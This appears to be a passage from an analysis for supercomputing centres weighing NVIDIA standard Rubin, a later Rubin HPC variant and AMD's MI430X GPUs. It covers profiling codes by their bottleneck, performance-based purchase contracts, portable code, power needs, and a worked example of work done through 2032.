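Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led NVIDIA to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which starts around the end of January 2027. That presumably means higher prices, so a centre that intends to buy in 2027 should try to get a fixed quotation early.

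AMD's MI430X, due in 2027, is the stronger candidate for programs that need native FP64, if it meets AMD's projection of 288 TFLOPS. For programs limited by memory bandwidth, its projected lead over standard Rubin is about 21%. The centre would also have to port its CUDA code. A program that already runs on AMD hardware may need only tuning, while one with thousands of lines of hand-written CUDA could take a programmer a year.

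Some codes don't run on GPUs at all. For those, NVIDIA announced a rack of 192 Vera CPUs at SC26. The German climate computing centre DKRZ has chosen Vera CPUs for its next machine, HLRE-5. Each CPU has up to 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so the rack has up to about 230 TB/s, the same as 12 standard Rubin GPUs. But the rack has about 300 TB of memory, compared with 3.5 TB of HBM in those GPUs. A centre whose climate model runs only on CPUs would gain nothing from Rubin HPC until someone rewrites the model.

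A centre loses little by waiting if its current machine is still fairly new. If the machine is old, the centre gives up a year or more of much faster computing, and often pays more for repairs and electricity in the meantime. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a better offer, because memory is in short supply and NVIDIA hasn't announced a price.

### What a centre can do today

The most useful preparation is to find out what limits the centre's own programs. Job records show which codes use the most machine time, and at many sites a handful account for most of it. Programmers can then profile those codes to see where the time goes, and sort them by what limits each one most.

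| Limit | How to recognise it | Rubin HPC details needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Lowering the GPU's clock by 20% makes the run take about 25% longer | FP32, native FP64 and emulated FP64 speeds |
| Memory bandwidth | Memory runs near its top speed and the program uses most of the bytes it fetches | HBM bandwidth |
| Scattered access | The GPU fetches several times as many bytes as the program uses | How sparse data acceleration works |
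| Links | The run slows down when the centre adds GPUs and gives each the same amount of work | NVLink 7 and network bandwidth |

The clock test can mislead on its own. A lower clock usually slows the GPU's caches as well, so a program that mostly reads from cache would look limited by arithmetic. The profiler's count of arithmetic operations will show whether arithmetic is the actual limit.

A purchase contract should specify how fast these programs must run. It can name the programs, the input files, the accuracy of the results and the maximum power, and let the centre withhold payment until the machine passes. When NVIDIA cut standard Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13%, a buyer with a contract for a certain number of GPUs would have received a slower machine for the same money, but a supplier who had promised a running time would have had to make up the difference, for example by adding GPUs.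 Doudna's goals are partly in this form. Harris gives them as ten times the application performance of Doudna's predecessor for two to three times the power.

For a chip that isn't finished, the contract also needs a latest delivery date and a choice of remedies, such as cancelling the order or accepting another chip that passes the same tests. The tests have to measure accuracy because a supplier could otherwise meet the required running time by using lower-precision arithmetic.

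Portable code makes those remedies usable. Kokkos, a C++ library, lets programmers write a loop once and compile it for NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs or CPUs. AMD's hipSPARSE provides one set of sparse-matrix functions that call cuSPARSE on NVIDIA hardware and AMD's own library on AMD hardware. If NVIDIA makes sparse data acceleration available only through cuSPARSE, a program that uses hipSPARSE could still benefit. Hand-tuned CUDA can be faster than portable code, so programmers should compare the two on the loops that take the most time.

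Better software can also speed up the machine a centre already owns. Deutscher notes that customers waiting for the chip can use the CUDA-X libraries NVIDIA released at SC26. One of them, cuSpa, speeds up the analysis of cell shapes.

Finally, the building may need electrical and cooling upgrades. Kuo gives the maximum power of a standard Rubin GPU as 2,300 watts, so the GPUs alone in a full rack of 144 would draw 331 kilowatts. The earlier clock and voltage examples suggest that 75% more cores could raise the power by 7% to 75%, which would put a Rubin HPC GPU at roughly 2.5 to 4 kilowatts. That range is too wide for ordering cooling equipment, but a centre can check now whether its electricity supply could grow.

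### A worked example

An imaginary university centre has an old cluster of A100 GPUs and can afford to replace it once, with about the same number of GPUs. Its staff borrow a standard Rubin node and measure each main code's share of the running time. They then estimate how fast each code would run on the alternatives, counting its speed on standard Rubin as 1.

| Code and its limit | Share of time | Rubin HPC, cautious | Rubin HPC, optimistic | MI430X |
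|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate model (bandwidth) | 45% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| Engineering solver (scattered access) | 25% | 1.25 | 2.45 | 1.21 |
| Quantum chemistry (matrix arithmetic) | 15% | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| Turbulence code (network) | 15% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four together | 100% | 1.13 | 1.68 | 1.22 |

The cautious case assumes 24 TB/s of memory bandwidth, no benefit from sparse data acceleration and fewer Tensor Cores than standard Rubin. The optimistic case assumes 33.6 TB/s, 75% more Tensor Cores and a further 1.4x speedup on the engineering solver from finer memory access. The MI430X column uses AMD's projected specifications. All three assume the same network as standard Rubin.

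The last row divides each share by its speed, adds the results and takes the inverse. For the cautious case:

1 / (0.45 / 1.25 + 0.25 / 1.25 + 0.15 / 0.87 + 0.15 / 1) = 1.13

The staff then add up the work each choice would do from the start of 2028 to the end of 2032, counting a year of work by the standard Rubin machine as 1. The old cluster runs until its replacement opens and does a tenth as much work per year as the standard Rubin machine, in line with the A100's memory bandwidth of about 2 TB/s.

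| Choice | In service | Work done by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Rubin | Start of 2028 | 5.0 |
| MI430X | Mid-2028 | 5.5 |
| Rubin HPC, cautious | Mid-2029 | 4.1 |
| Rubin HPC, optimistic | Mid-2029 | 6.0 |

To match standard Rubin, Rubin HPC would have to run the centre's mix of codes 1.39 times as fast. It exceeds that in the optimistic case, but the advantage disappears if each GPU costs over 21% more, because the centre could buy fewer of them. A one-year delay would also reduce the optimistic total to about 4.5. Stopping the count in 2032 favours the earlier purchase, because a machine that opens in 2029 would have more of its life left. Even so, waiting is better only if the specification, the price and the date all turn out well, so the centre decides not to wait.

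On these figures, the MI430X does about a tenth more work than standard Rubin. But in this example, a quarter of the centre's work depends on a commercial engineering solver that runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, so the centre buys standard Rubin. If the solver also ran on AMD GPUs, the centre would ask both companies to bid, and AMD would start with an advantage.

The centre spends 80% of its money in 2027 and keeps 20% for an extension in 2029. If the extension uses Rubin HPC at standard Rubin's price, the total is between 4.8 and 5.2, so the reserve makes little difference to the amount of work done. But it lets the centre choose the extension after NVIDIA has published the specifications, and buy something else if Rubin HPC is late or disappointing.

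A centre that already had the same number of Blackwell GPUs would have more reason to wait. Its current machine would do about 42% as much work as standard Rubin on bandwidth-limited code, so Rubin HPC would need to be only 1.25 times as fast as standard Rubin for waiting to break even. That centre could put off the decision until NVIDIA publishes Rubin HPC's memory bandwidth and price.
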